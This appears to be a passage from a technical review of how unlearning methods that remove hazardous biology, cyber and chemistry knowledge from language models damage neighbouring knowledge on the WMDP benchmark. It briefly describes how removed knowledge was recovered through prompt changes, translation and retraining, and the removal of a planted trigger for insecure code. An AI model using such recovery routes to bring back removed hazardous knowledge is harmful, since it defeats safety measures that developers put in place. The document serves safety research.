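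UUE has the same weakness in a form that is easier to see. Wang and colleagues leave the original weights alone and insert a small extra matrix U, called an adapter, into several middle layers (12 to 18 in Zephyr-7B). It starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They then do the following:

1. Run the retain set through the model and collect its activations at each chosen layer as the columns of a matrix H_R.
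2. Find the directions in which these activations are almost zero. These are the eigenvectors of H_R·H_Rᵀ with eigenvalues below a small threshold γ.
3. Build a projection N that keeps only those directions, and allow only changes to the adapter of the form ΔU·N.
4. Within that restriction, choose the change that moves activations on hazardous text toward the opposite of a pattern that would strengthen the model's original answer.

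The restriction gives a guarantee. The disturbance to the retained activations can't exceed √γ times the size of the change:

‖ΔU·N·H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖ΔU·N‖

The guarantee covers the texts in H_R. Introductory virology benefits only if it uses the same directions as those texts. Wang and colleagues name Wikitext as the retain set for the WMDP experiment, though their general description of the method also recommends harmless academic texts close to the target. They also note that the method can't change anything if hazardous text uses only directions that the retained text also uses. A retain set full of general virology would therefore protect virology better but probably make the removal weaker.

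The results suggest that UUE removed hazardous knowledge incompletely and still did considerable damage. On Zephyr-7B it lowered MMLU by 12 points and left WMDP biology at 37.0%, well above guessing. A version with a smaller adapter did slightly better, with 35.8% on WMDP biology and 49.3% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues call this an improvement over RMU, which did worse on both tests in their own run. But when Dang and colleagues ran RMU on the same model, it scored 28.8% on WMDP biology and 56.8% on MMLU, better than UUE on both. UUE's claimed advantage on Zephyr-7B therefore depends on comparing it with Wang and colleagues' weak run of RMU.

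The two methods are closer on Yi-34B, which scored 71.0% on MMLU after UUE and 70.6% after RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues reported the same 70.6% for the RMU model whose virology score had fallen to 22.3%. The gap of 0.4 points is about what a complete rescue of virology would add, but it is also about as large as the sampling error of an exam with 14,000 questions. The average therefore can't show whether introductory virology survived UUE or collapsed as it did under RMU. UUE also left WMDP biology at 45.2%, so Yi-34B kept about two fifths of its measurable hazardous knowledge, and some of any surviving virology would be knowledge that a developer wanted to remove.

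Wang and colleagues probably report MMLU scores for the whole exam, although they describe the measure as "focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity", which would make it a measure of loss in closely related subjects. Their score for the original Yi-34B, 72.6%, is identical to the one Li, Pan and colleagues reported for the whole exam.

### RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of why removal also damages knowledge of nearby biology. They collected a model's activations on hazardous biology text and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The leading components correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or to common English words such as "the". Lower-ranked components correspond to specialist details, such as work on a particular virus strain.

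They then checked where older removal methods change the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, between 33% and 41% of the change within the components they analysed fell on the 50 leading ones, where the model handles viruses and infections in general. For RepSelect the share was about 6%. They left out RMU because it changes too few layers for a layer-by-layer comparison. If this account is right, a forget set of specialist papers can damage a model's knowledge of elementary virology because the papers are mostly about viruses and the methods change whichever components are most active.

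RepSelect passes through the forget set once and adds up the gradients for each of the model's feed-forward weight matrices, the part of a layer that seems to store most facts. Before applying the total, it shrinks the leading directions. For a vector a, with leading directions v_i and their strengths λ_i, the shrunken version is:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i) · ⟨a, v_i⟩ · v_i

The sum runs over the 512 strongest directions, and λ_min is the lowest strength among them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component, and everything outside the 512 is unchanged. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that computes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squared strengths, because it should give the most forgetting for a given change on harmless text, but they ran their main experiments with the older version.

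The paper's own data suggest a less clean separation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 leading components account for about 43% of the variation in the hazardous text and 14% of the variation in ordinary biology text. Harmless biology text varies much more along each of these components than along the later ones, which supports the decision to leave them intact. But they are also the components that best distinguish the two kinds of text. Among components 300 to 400 the shares are much closer, at 5.0% and 3.6%. The later components therefore matter less to harmless biology but are not specific to hazardous biology.

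In Sondej and colleagues' examples from Qwen3-8B, the sentences that most strongly activate component 399 include statements that *Bordetella pertussis*, the cause of whooping cough, is a bacterium and that Lassa virus causes Lassa fever in West Africa. Every medical student learns facts like these. They were in the forget set because Sondej and colleagues built it by paraphrasing WMDP questions, some of which are elementary. Even a method that worked perfectly on this forget set would therefore remove some things that doctors need to know.

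The forget set is also small, with 567 passages, three for each of 189 exam questions. The researchers tested removal on 95 other questions. The retain set was 1,000 passages of ordinary biology from the web, which should protect neighbouring knowledge better than Wikipedia does. But they limited damage by stopping each run when the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages had drifted too far from the original model's.

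Under that limit, RepSelect lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to the correct answer from 16.8% to 1.7%. The probability rose to 3.3% after an attacker retrained the model on similar material. RMU and the other older methods barely changed the probability. Sondej and colleagues measured this probability rather than accuracy on four options, so the results don't compare directly with other WMDP scores.

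The MMLU losses in the table are tiny. A fall of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 28 correct answers, and Yi-34B lost nearly twice that many in virology alone after RMU. This is the best evidence from any of the new methods that virology may have survived, although small gains in other subjects could hide a virology loss. A second set of MMLU scores for the same model weakens this evidence. When Sondej and colleagues varied the permitted drift on Wikipedia, they gave the original model's score as 71.3% instead of 64.0%, presumably because they ran the exam differently. After RepSelect, the model scored between 68.7% and 70.4% at the stricter limits, a loss of 0.9 to 2.6 points, which is large enough to include a collapse in virology. At the two loosest limits, MMLU fell to 61.4% and 49.4%.

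They also ran one small test that comes closer to measuring nearby knowledge. They gave each model the first 64 tokens of 57 held-out web passages, apparently of ordinary biology, and measured the share of words in the true continuation that also appeared in the model's. The original Llama-3.1-8B matched 31.3% and the RepSelect version 30.8%. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can match many words through ordinary grammar and vocabulary, so the test would probably miss the loss of particular facts.

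### Changing the forget set

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the texts used for forgetting. Their BiForget procedure has the model write its own forget set before unlearning, on the theory that its writing will match what it knows. The model lists concepts in the field and writes questions, answers and short texts about each one. The researchers then add 1,000 samples obtained with jailbreak prompts and 1,000 that the model seems to have memorised. The biology set has 9,196 passages of 128 tokens each, compared with 24,453 passages in the original WMDP set.

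With RMU on Llama-3-8B, the new set gave a slightly lower WMDP biology score than the original set and an MMLU score 3.6 points higher. That difference is too large to be chance on a 14,000-question exam. It amounts to about 500 answers, roughly ten times as many as virology could contribute, so most of the gain must have come from other subjects. The gain did not carry over to the other two removal methods. With ELM, MMLU was 57.3% with the new set and 61.6% with the original. With OBLIVIATE, it was 61.0% and 61.7%. All three methods removed more hazardous biology with the new set, but only RMU also kept a higher MMLU score.

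The other forget sets in the same experiment did much worse. With textbook-style passages written by another model, RMU left WMDP biology at 33.0% and MMLU at 45.0%. With passages filtered from a larger collection, it left biology at 55.8%, so most of the hazardous knowledge remained, and MMLU at 49.4%. Passages chosen by keyword removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU by less than 2 points. The model and the removal method were the same each time, so the range in MMLU, from 45.0% to 62.7%, shows how much the damage depends on the forget set.

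A self-written forget set could also damage a model's knowledge of introductory virology. When an 8-billion-parameter model writes about biosecurity, much of its output will probably be textbook material, because that is most of what it knows. RMU would then degrade the knowledge a student needs. This could happen even while the MMLU average improved, so the average can't rule it out.

### Removing all of biology

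Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove knowledge of biology itself, and theirs is the only study discussed here that scored medical subjects separately. They collected Wikipedia articles from four broad biology categories and all their subcategories to a depth of four, leaving in off-topic pages such as biographies of biologists to test the methods on messy data. The retain set came from history, physics and philosophy. They applied RMU and LLMU, an older method that Li, Pan and colleagues had tested, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B.

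They measured success by the average score on ten MMLU subjects. Three are in biology (virology, high school biology and college biology), and seven concern medicine or the human body (professional medicine, college medicine, clinical knowledge, anatomy, medical genetics, nutrition and human aging). They accepted a model once this average was below 20%, provided that its MMLU score stayed above 50% and its MT-Bench grade above 5. Each combination of model and method took about ten attempts.

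| | Zephyr-7B, LLMU | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Llama-3-8B, LLMU | Llama-3-8B, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subjects, before | 64.6 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Ten subjects, after | 7.4 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 47.2 | 38.6 | 57.2 | 34.2 |
| Best score after changing the prompt | 25.9 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 37.6 |
| After more training on ordinary web text | 64.7 | 59.9 | 71.3 | 69.5 |

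The scores of 7% to 14% are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no usable answer, which Doshi and Stickland counted as wrong. Dividing the second row by the third suggests that Zephyr-7B answered about 16% of the questions after LLMU and 25% after RMU. The 7% to 14% scores aren't comparable to the virology scores of Li, Pan and colleagues, who always took the most probable letter as the answer.

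There are no scores for individual subjects, but the averages are low enough to show that medicine declined along with biology. If Zephyr-7B had kept a score of 60% in professional medicine after RMU, the other nine subjects would have had to average about 4%. The forget set was meant to cover biology, and the researchers counted clinical subjects as biology, so this loss was intended and isn't collateral damage in the usual sense. But it does suggest that removing biology this broadly won't leave a working medical assistant.

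Real collateral damage appears in the remaining 47 subjects, where Llama-3-8B's average fell from 64.1% to 60.7% after LLMU and to 54.6% after RMU. LLMU did less damage than RMU by this measure, but it left the model barely able to predict ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts such text, so lower is better. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on web text rose from 13.6 to 38.6 after RMU and to 2,870 after LLMU, and Zephyr-7B's rose from 7.9 to over two billion after LLMU.

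When Doshi and Stickland used RMU to remove only the hazardous biology and computing in WMDP, perplexity rose to 16.5 instead of 38.6 on Llama-3-8B, and to 8.5 instead of 10.3 on Zephyr-7B. Even with this narrower target, MMLU and MT-Bench both fell by more than 5% in every case except RMU on Zephyr-7B, for which they used the finished model that Li, Pan and colleagues had released. Other groups measured similar losses for RMU on Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues found that MMLU fell by 5.9 points, and Xu and colleagues found a fall of 4.7. On Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues measured a fall of 1.3. RMU's reputation for small losses may therefore be partly due to careful tuning on Zephyr-7B.

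The last two rows of the table show that most of the biology was still in the weights. Showing the model five answered questions from an unrelated subject, or translating the question into a language such as Telugu, recovered part of it. Further training on general web text, with no special biology in it, restored nearly all of it, in most cases within 100 steps. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the two methods teach the model to filter the knowledge rather than erase it. For a medical user this is as bad as erasure, because retraining to recover the anatomy would also bring back the hazardous knowledge.

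Removing only biosecurity knowledge should hurt medicine much less than this, and Li, Pan and colleagues hoped it would do almost no harm. The MMLU average is a poor measure of the damage to medical knowledge. Anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine have 573 questions in total, so a 5-point loss in all three would mean about 29 fewer correct answers and lower the MMLU average by 0.2 points. That is as large as the whole loss that Sondej and colleagues report for RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B.

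## Computer science and coding after cyber knowledge is removed

Removing knowledge of hacking from a model can harm its knowledge of security that defenders need, such as how malware behaves and how encryption fails. It can also harm the model's knowledge of general computer science, such as data structures, operating systems and networks, and its ability to write working code. Multiple-choice exams can detect a loss of security or computer science knowledge, but testing whether the model still writes working code requires running the code.

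*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on general computer science. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed AGTAO, used the two small MMLU exams in computer science and computer security. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) measured how well models still predicted written answers to general computing questions. Only *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran the programs its models wrote, but it had removed insecure code, not knowledge of attacks.

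### Concepts to forget and concepts to retain

Lang and colleagues built a test called UNCD-Cyber, which splits computing concepts into those a model should forget and those it should retain. The concepts to forget come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques, such as guessing passwords by brute force, by the attacker's purpose, such as stealing credentials. The concepts to retain come from CS-Bench, an existing computer science exam. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students checked them.

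About 34,000 questions cover attacks. Most test a single technique, and about 8,000 harder ones describe a scenario that involves about two. The retained part has 1,932 questions: 614 on data structures and algorithms, 600 on computer organisation, 399 on networks and 319 on operating systems. With that many questions, a score varies by chance by only about one percentage point.

Security teams use the same MITRE catalogue to recognise intrusions, so the knowledge UNCD-Cyber marks for removal includes some that defenders use. Its retained questions can therefore measure damage to a model's knowledge of computer science, but not of defensive security.

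For the unlearning texts, Lang and colleagues collected reports on real cyber threats and had GPT-4o rate each from 0 to 5 for relevance to offensive operations. Reports rated 5 became the forget set, and those rated below 2 became the retain set. The researchers discarded the rest to keep the two sets clearly apart. The retain set also consists of threat reports, so it presumably contains little about sorting algorithms or processor design.

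They then tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler relative that limits how much the model changes from the original, use only the forget set. They also ran each of these two with ordinary training on the retain set ("retain training" in the table) and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set ("prediction matching"). The other two methods were RMU and task vectors. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. All scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

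| Method | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Computer science | MMLU | Mistral-7B: attacks | Computer science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 56.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
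| NPO | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| NPO, retain training | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| NPO, prediction matching | 57.4 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| Task vectors | 56.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 25.8 |

Gradient ascent with retain training gives the clearest result on Llama-3-8B. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but accuracy on computer science, a subject close to the cyber knowledge that Lang and colleagues wanted to remove, fell by 27 points, from 57.2% to 30.2%. That drop erased 84% of the model's original lead over random guessing. The model could still answer questions on law and history, so it had not broken down altogether.

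No method removed most of the attack knowledge from either model without seriously damaging computer science knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, the three methods that brought the attack score below 30% left the computer science score at 33% or lower. On Mistral-7B, the best of the methods that brought the attack score below 30% was NPO with retain training, but the model lost half of its measurable computer science knowledge. Most methods that preserved computer science knowledge removed little attack knowledge. For example, prediction matching left the attack scores within about 7 points of the originals.

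In a rough check using the published scores for the original Llama-3-8B and its eight unlearned versions, the computer science score tracked hazardous knowledge much more closely than MMLU, the broad retention score, did. The attack score has a correlation of 0.96 with the computer science score and 0.49 with MMLU. On Mistral-7B both correlations are above 0.9, mainly because the aggressive methods severely damaged the whole model.

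Computer science survived in the RMU rows, but these rows deserve little weight because RMU removed hardly any cyber knowledge. Lang and colleagues used the settings that Li, Pan and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr-7B, and on Llama-3-8B these lowered the attack score by only 3 points.

Exam scores also did not reflect damage to the model's conversational ability. After gradient ascent with prediction matching, Llama-3-8B still scored 52.1% in computer science, but its MT-Bench grade for conversation fell from 5.62 to 1.01, close to the lowest possible grade of 1.

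Lang and colleagues also wanted to know which attack concepts survived, and for this they borrowed cognitive diagnosis from education research. The technique infers which concepts a student has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated every model, including copies saved partway through unlearning, as a student, and fitted a formula of this form:

P(correct answer) = σ( f( (θ − β) ⊙ Q ) )

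Here θ is the student's mastery of each concept, β is the question's difficulty on each concept, Q marks the concepts that the question tests, f is an increasing function, and σ turns the result into a probability. They found that removal was uneven. Gradient ascent with retain training removed the most knowledge of "command-and-control" (how attackers direct machines they have taken over) and left some knowledge of "collection" (gathering data to steal), although the overall attack score was below chance. They measured the retained concepts by plain accuracy, which fell for data structures and computer organisation under the more aggressive methods.

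They then tried removing the concepts the model still knew, one at a time. GPT-4o wrote new texts about a chosen concept, such as privilege escalation, and they repeated unlearning with those texts. This lowered the model's mastery of the chosen concepts but also reduced its general ability somewhat further. Finer targeting improved the removal but did not repair the damage to computer science.

### Computer security and computer science on Zephyr-7B

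Li, Zhang and colleagues measured defensive knowledge in Zephyr-7B more directly, using MMLU's computer security exam. Besides the methods above, they tested SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model), projected-gradient unlearning, and latent adversarial training, which trains the model against simulated attempts to revive the forgotten knowledge. WMDP-Cyber is the computing part of WMDP.

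| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 29.9 | 57.5 | 49 | 37 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 26.7 | 57.6 | 46 | 32 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 57.2 | 47 | 65 |
| NPO, retain training | 44.1 | 57.0 | 50 | 64 |
| NPO, prediction matching | 43.7 | 57.3 | 50 | 63 |
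| SimNPO, retain training | 43.4 | 57.8 | 50 | 66 |
| Projected gradient | 32.5 | 57.8 | 50 | 62 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 55.9 | 50 | 46 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

The lowest score in the table is 15% in college computer science, after plain gradient ascent. That model also scored 24.7% on the whole of MMLU, about what guessing would give, so its computer science score reflects a general collapse. Getting 15 out of 100 is somewhat worse than guessing, perhaps because the broken model favoured an answer letter that was seldom correct.

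The protected versions of gradient ascent did more selective harm. Computer security fell from 65% to 37% with retain training and to 32% with prediction matching, while MMLU changed by about half a point in each case. RMU and latent adversarial training lowered computer security by about 20 points, compared with the 38 points that Li, Pan and colleagues measured for RMU on Yi-34B. College computer science fell by no more than 4 points under any of these methods, a drop that could be due to chance.

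This differs from Lang and colleagues' result on Llama-3-8B, where computer science scores collapsed. Zephyr-7B started at only 50% in college computer science, so it had less to lose and any loss was harder to detect. The forget sets also differed, and the strength of the removal probably did too. Prediction matching removed almost nothing in the UNCD-Cyber experiment but lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score almost to chance, so results for methods with the same name don't transfer between setups.

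The NPO methods look safe in the table because they had almost no effect, with none lowering the WMDP-Cyber score by even a full point. Projected-gradient unlearning removed about 60% of the measurable hazardous knowledge, and the model then answered 3 fewer computer security questions correctly.

AGTAO has by far the best results. Its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell to the level of guessing, while its accuracy on computer security rose from 65% to 68%, a gain of 3 questions that is noise. If this result holds up, a method can separate attack knowledge from defence knowledge, which would count against the view of Li, Pan and colleagues that most cybersecurity knowledge is equally useful for both. But the two exams overlap in subject, so it is surprising that a model could be reduced to guessing on one and lose nothing on the other. One of the audits of WMDP-Cyber gives a further reason for caution.

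### Harmless questions in the hazardous exam

Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. They included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which one compresses files. Linux users need to know these things, and a model that has lost only hazardous knowledge should still answer the questions correctly.

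A perfect method would therefore not score 25%. Easley and Farquhar worked with Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% on WMDP-Cyber before removal. Suppose that after a perfect removal it guesses on the 108 hazardous questions and does as well as before on the 20 harmless ones:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest, so 58% is probably too low for them. If the model gets all 20 right, the ideal score is higher:

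(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 1.00) / 128 = (27 + 20) / 128 ≈ 0.37

After a perfect removal, a model would thus ideally score between 30% and 37%. The sample is small, and the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be between 10% and 23%. But the sample's 16% is close to the 14% of questions that Li, Pan and colleagues labelled "Background Knowledge".

Method papers usually treat 25% as the goal, which favors methods that also remove harmless computing knowledge. Suppose two methods both erase all the hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B. One leaves the model able to answer every question on file permissions and compression and scores 37%, while the other destroys that knowledge too and scores 25%. A reader who takes 25% as perfect would conclude that the first method had left about a third of the hazardous knowledge in place. A researcher who tunes a method for the lowest score will also pick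 settings that damage elementary computing knowledge, since below about 30% there is no hazardous knowledge left to remove.

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, gives an ideal score of at least 28%. After AGTAO it scored 25.3%, so it had probably lost some ability to answer the harmless questions too, even though its computer security score was intact. The gap of 2.7 points is about 54 questions, nearly three times the chance variation on an exam of this size, though it could be smaller because the share of harmless questions is uncertain. To find out whether AGTAO spared ordinary computing knowledge or only the kind MMLU tests, someone would need to rerun the experiment and score the harmless questions separately.

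Easley and Farquhar stood to benefit from a higher target score. Their own method, LIRA, trains a classifier to tell hazardous questions from harmless ones using the model's internal activations, then changes the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. They stopped training once the WMDP-Cyber score fell below 38%, and Gemma 2 9B finished at 37%. That score is ideal only if the model answers all the harmless questions correctly. If it answers 58% of them correctly, LIRA left about 7 points of hazardous knowledge behind.

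### Answers that the forget set does not contain

In the other audit, *SHRED* reports that only 46.1% of WMDP-Cyber's correct answers share a keyword with the computing forget set, compared with 92.9% for biology. A keyword was any word of seven letters or more, excluding common words, and a match anywhere in the texts counted.

The keyword count misses some real overlap because it ignores short technical words, such as the names of many hacking tools. It also counts accidental matches, which seem to be the bigger problem. They make up four of the five matches behind the researchers' estimate that the forget set teaches 10 to 15% of the exam. In one, the answer concerned a special character in a Windows password, while the matching text was about the memory of Android graphics chips and happened to include "specially". In another, the question asked where to place a guard value next to a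 program's return address, while the text discussed network hardware addresses. Of the five, only a question about Empire, a tool for controlling hacked machines, matched a text that taught something close to the answer.

Zephyr-7B scores 19 points above guessing on WMDP-Cyber. If the forget set teaches 10 to 15% of the questions, and the model knows those about as well as the rest, then perfectly removing what the texts teach would lower its score by only 2 or 3 points. *SHRED* measured a drop of about 3 to 5 points for its own method. More aggressive settings lowered the score further, but the MMLU score collapsed. The researchers concluded that WMDP is outside the scope of their method. They have an interest in that conclusion, but this rough calculation supports it.

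To lower the score from 44% to 25%, a method has to reduce accuracy on hundreds of questions that the forget set never answers. RMU does this by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field. Li, Pan and colleagues might reply that they intended this, since the forget set was meant to sample a dangerous subject, not list all its facts. That is a fair defence of the exam, but the disruption reaches harmless parts of the subject for the same reason that it reaches dangerous parts the forget set doesn't cover.

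Some of these questions test skills that any programmer needs. One of the five in the audit gives a C program that repeatedly mixes and rotates numbers and asks for its output. Another asks what a short macro does (it downloads a file and runs it). Someone who reads code well can work out both answers without having been taught them. If a method reduces a model's accuracy on such questions to chance, it has probably damaged the model's ability to follow what a program does.

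Another fault in the forget set could widen the damage. Easley and Farquhar found that many of its documents are text copies of GitHub project pages, with three sentences or fewer of real content among the menus and buttons. A method that scrambles everything in these documents also scrambles the standard page text of GitHub, where programmers share their work. Before their experiments, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, discard the useless documents and turn the rest into questions and answers. Methods that train on the raw pages lack the protection of this step.

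### Working code

None of these studies tested whether a model could still write working programs after WMDP-Cyber removal, so the effect on real coding is unmeasured. Standard tests given before and after removal could measure it. HumanEval runs a model's solutions to short programming tasks against test cases, MBPP does the same with basic Python problems, and SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in existing software.

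Easley and Farquhar came closest, and they describe LIRA as having no impact on harmless coding knowledge. They measured how well the model predicts correct written answers to general computing questions. After LIRA or RMU, the average prediction error on these answers was unchanged to one decimal place on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although WMDP-Cyber scores fell by 19 to 24 points. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on harmless text, lowered WMDP-Cyber by only about 1 point and raised the error on Gemma by 1.9. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, each word of a correct answer became nearly seven times less likely on average.

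These results are somewhat reassuring about elementary computing, but the test answers came from the same collection as the retain set, so they covered material that the training directly protected. A model can also rate a good explanation of a loop as plausible without being able to write a working loop. Easley and Farquhar did check code in a separate experiment, but it removed a planted trigger that made models write insecure programs, not cyber knowledge.

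Jiang and colleagues ran the only proper coding test. They used CodeLlama-7B, a model specialised for programming, and CyberSecEval, a collection of 1,916 samples of insecure code in eight programming languages, covering 50 known types of weakness. They first trained the model on these samples to make sure it had learned them, then tried to make it forget them. To measure forgetting, they gave the model the code that comes before a weakness and checked whether its continuation resembled the original or contained a flaw that an automatic scanner could find. They measured its remaining coding ability with HumanEval.

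They compared four existing methods with their own, called PROD. The existing methods were gradient ascent, NPO and two that also train the model to give a stock reply such as "I don't know" (DPO and FLAT). PROD works on one token of the unwanted code at a time. It sets the probability of that token, y, to zero and shares it among the other tokens in proportion:

p′(w) = p(w) / (1 − p(y)) for every token w other than y

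It then keeps only the most likely tokens, which together make up 80% of the probability, and trains the model to match the resulting distribution. The model learns to write an alternative that was already among its likely outputs, which should usually still be valid code.

In a different task, existing methods removed about 90% of the material in 100 copyrighted code files, by the paper's measure, but the model's HumanEval performance fell by more than 60%. Some of the unlearned models refused to write code at all, some repeated line breaks or a marker left over from training, and others produced programs with broken syntax.

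For insecure code, Jiang and colleagues plot HumanEval results against forgetting and score each method by the share of rival results that it at least matches on both measures and beats on one. PROD scored 0.70, NPO 0.25, gradient ascent 0.13, FLAT 0.06 and DPO zero. These scores rank the methods but don't show how many programming problems the models could no longer solve. The loss is probably smaller than in the copyright task, because the insecure samples are shorter and Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting longer code harms coding ability more.

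Removing insecure code is meant to make a model write safer programs, not to remove its knowledge of attacks, so defenders would welcome it. But the forget set is ordinary code with a flaw in it, and programmers want the model to keep everything except the flaw. WMDP's computing forget set comes from GitHub, so it also contains ordinary code that programmers want the model to keep.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the nature of code, in which one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. This is plausible, but the four existing methods also had no retain set. When Lang and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO without one, Llama-3-8B fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU and could no longer hold a conversation, so omitting the retain set ruins prose as well as code. Jiang and colleagues did not test RMU, which does have a retain set.

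## Chemistry: why the removal was not tried at first, and what has been measured since

Li and colleagues wrote 408 WMDP questions on chemical weapons and explosives but did not try to remove this knowledge from a model. They considered the questions useful for measuring hazard, but were less certain that removing the knowledge would reduce risk enough to justify the damage to a model's general abilities. They did not run an experiment to estimate that damage.

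Many later researchers have also left out chemistry. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists the 408 chemistry questions but removes only biology and computing knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and computing scores into one measure of forgetting, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests the same two fields. The reason may also be practical, since Li and colleagues assembled forget sets only for biology and computing, and anyone who wants to remove chemistry knowledge has to find suitable texts first.

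### What the chemistry exam covers

The exam follows the steps an attacker would take, from buying the starting materials to releasing the finished compound. The table's last column, which is not from Li and colleagues, gives some obvious legitimate users of each kind of knowledge.

| Category | Questions | What it covers | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 127 | basic science of the materials and their properties | chemistry students |
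| Synthesis | 78 | preparing the compounds | drug and industrial chemists |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | devices, and ways to disperse a compound | safety engineers |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | variants of known agents, likely emergency responses | toxicologists, emergency planners |
| Sourcing | 41 | getting materials outside regulated laboratories | regulators |
| Analysis | 21 | confirming a compound's identity and purity | forensic and quality-control laboratories |
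| Purification | 19 | cleaning up crude products | most chemistry laboratories |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | moving materials without being caught | customs and airport security |

General knowledge makes up 31% of the chemistry exam, compared with 14% for its nearest equivalent in the computing exam, "Background Knowledge". Other categories also draw on ordinary science. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker has to understand properties such as vapour pressure and solubility to deploy a chemical weapon, as well as how the compound harms the body. These topics belong to physical chemistry and toxicology. Nerve agents and many common insecticides block the same enzyme, so a model that has lost the mechanism of one has probably lost that of the other.

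Some arithmetic shows how little a chemistry score says about hazardous knowledge. Suppose that a model knows the answer to every general knowledge question and guesses on the other 281:

(127 + 281 × 0.25) / 408 ≈ 0.48

Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in the main removal experiment below, scored 47.8%. Either score could come entirely from general knowledge. This is unlikely, because a model that knows the properties of every agent would presumably know something about making them, but the published totals don't rule it out. The stronger models, Yi-34B and GPT-4, scored 58.6% and 64.7%, so they must have more than general knowledge.

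The low chemistry scores also support Li and colleagues' doubt about the benefit of removal. GPT-4 scored much higher on the biology exam, at 82.2%, so it had much less chemistry knowledge to lose, at least as these exams measure it. Li and colleagues' account of the threat also suggests that attackers need more than knowledge, since large suppliers won't sell to someone without a registered laboratory, and a makeshift one can't easily control temperature or keep out oxygen. But they reject a similar argument in biology, saying that testing for knowledge is worthwhile even if equipment and reagents are the bottleneck. The case for leaving chemistry alone therefore depends more on the collateral damage, which they didn't measure.

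### Chemistry scores after the removal of biology and computing

They did give the chemistry exam to models after removing biology and computing knowledge from them. The first three rows of the table are for RMU and the rest are for the older methods on Zephyr-7B.

| Model and method | WMDP chemistry, before → after | All of MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
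| Yi-34B, RMU | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 45.8 → 41.4 | 58.1 → 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.8 → 40.4 | 58.1 → 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 45.8 → 33.8 | 58.1 → 40.7 |

RMU barely affected chemistry. The largest fall, on Yi-34B, was a net loss of 13 correct answers out of 408, which could be chance, while the same model lost 35 points in virology. This fits the view that RMU scrambles whatever resembles its forget set. Questions about toxic compounds apparently don't resemble papers on viruses or GitHub pages on hacking closely enough to be affected. SSD erased more than half of Zephyr-7B's margin over guessing in chemistry, as part of the broad damage it did to the model.

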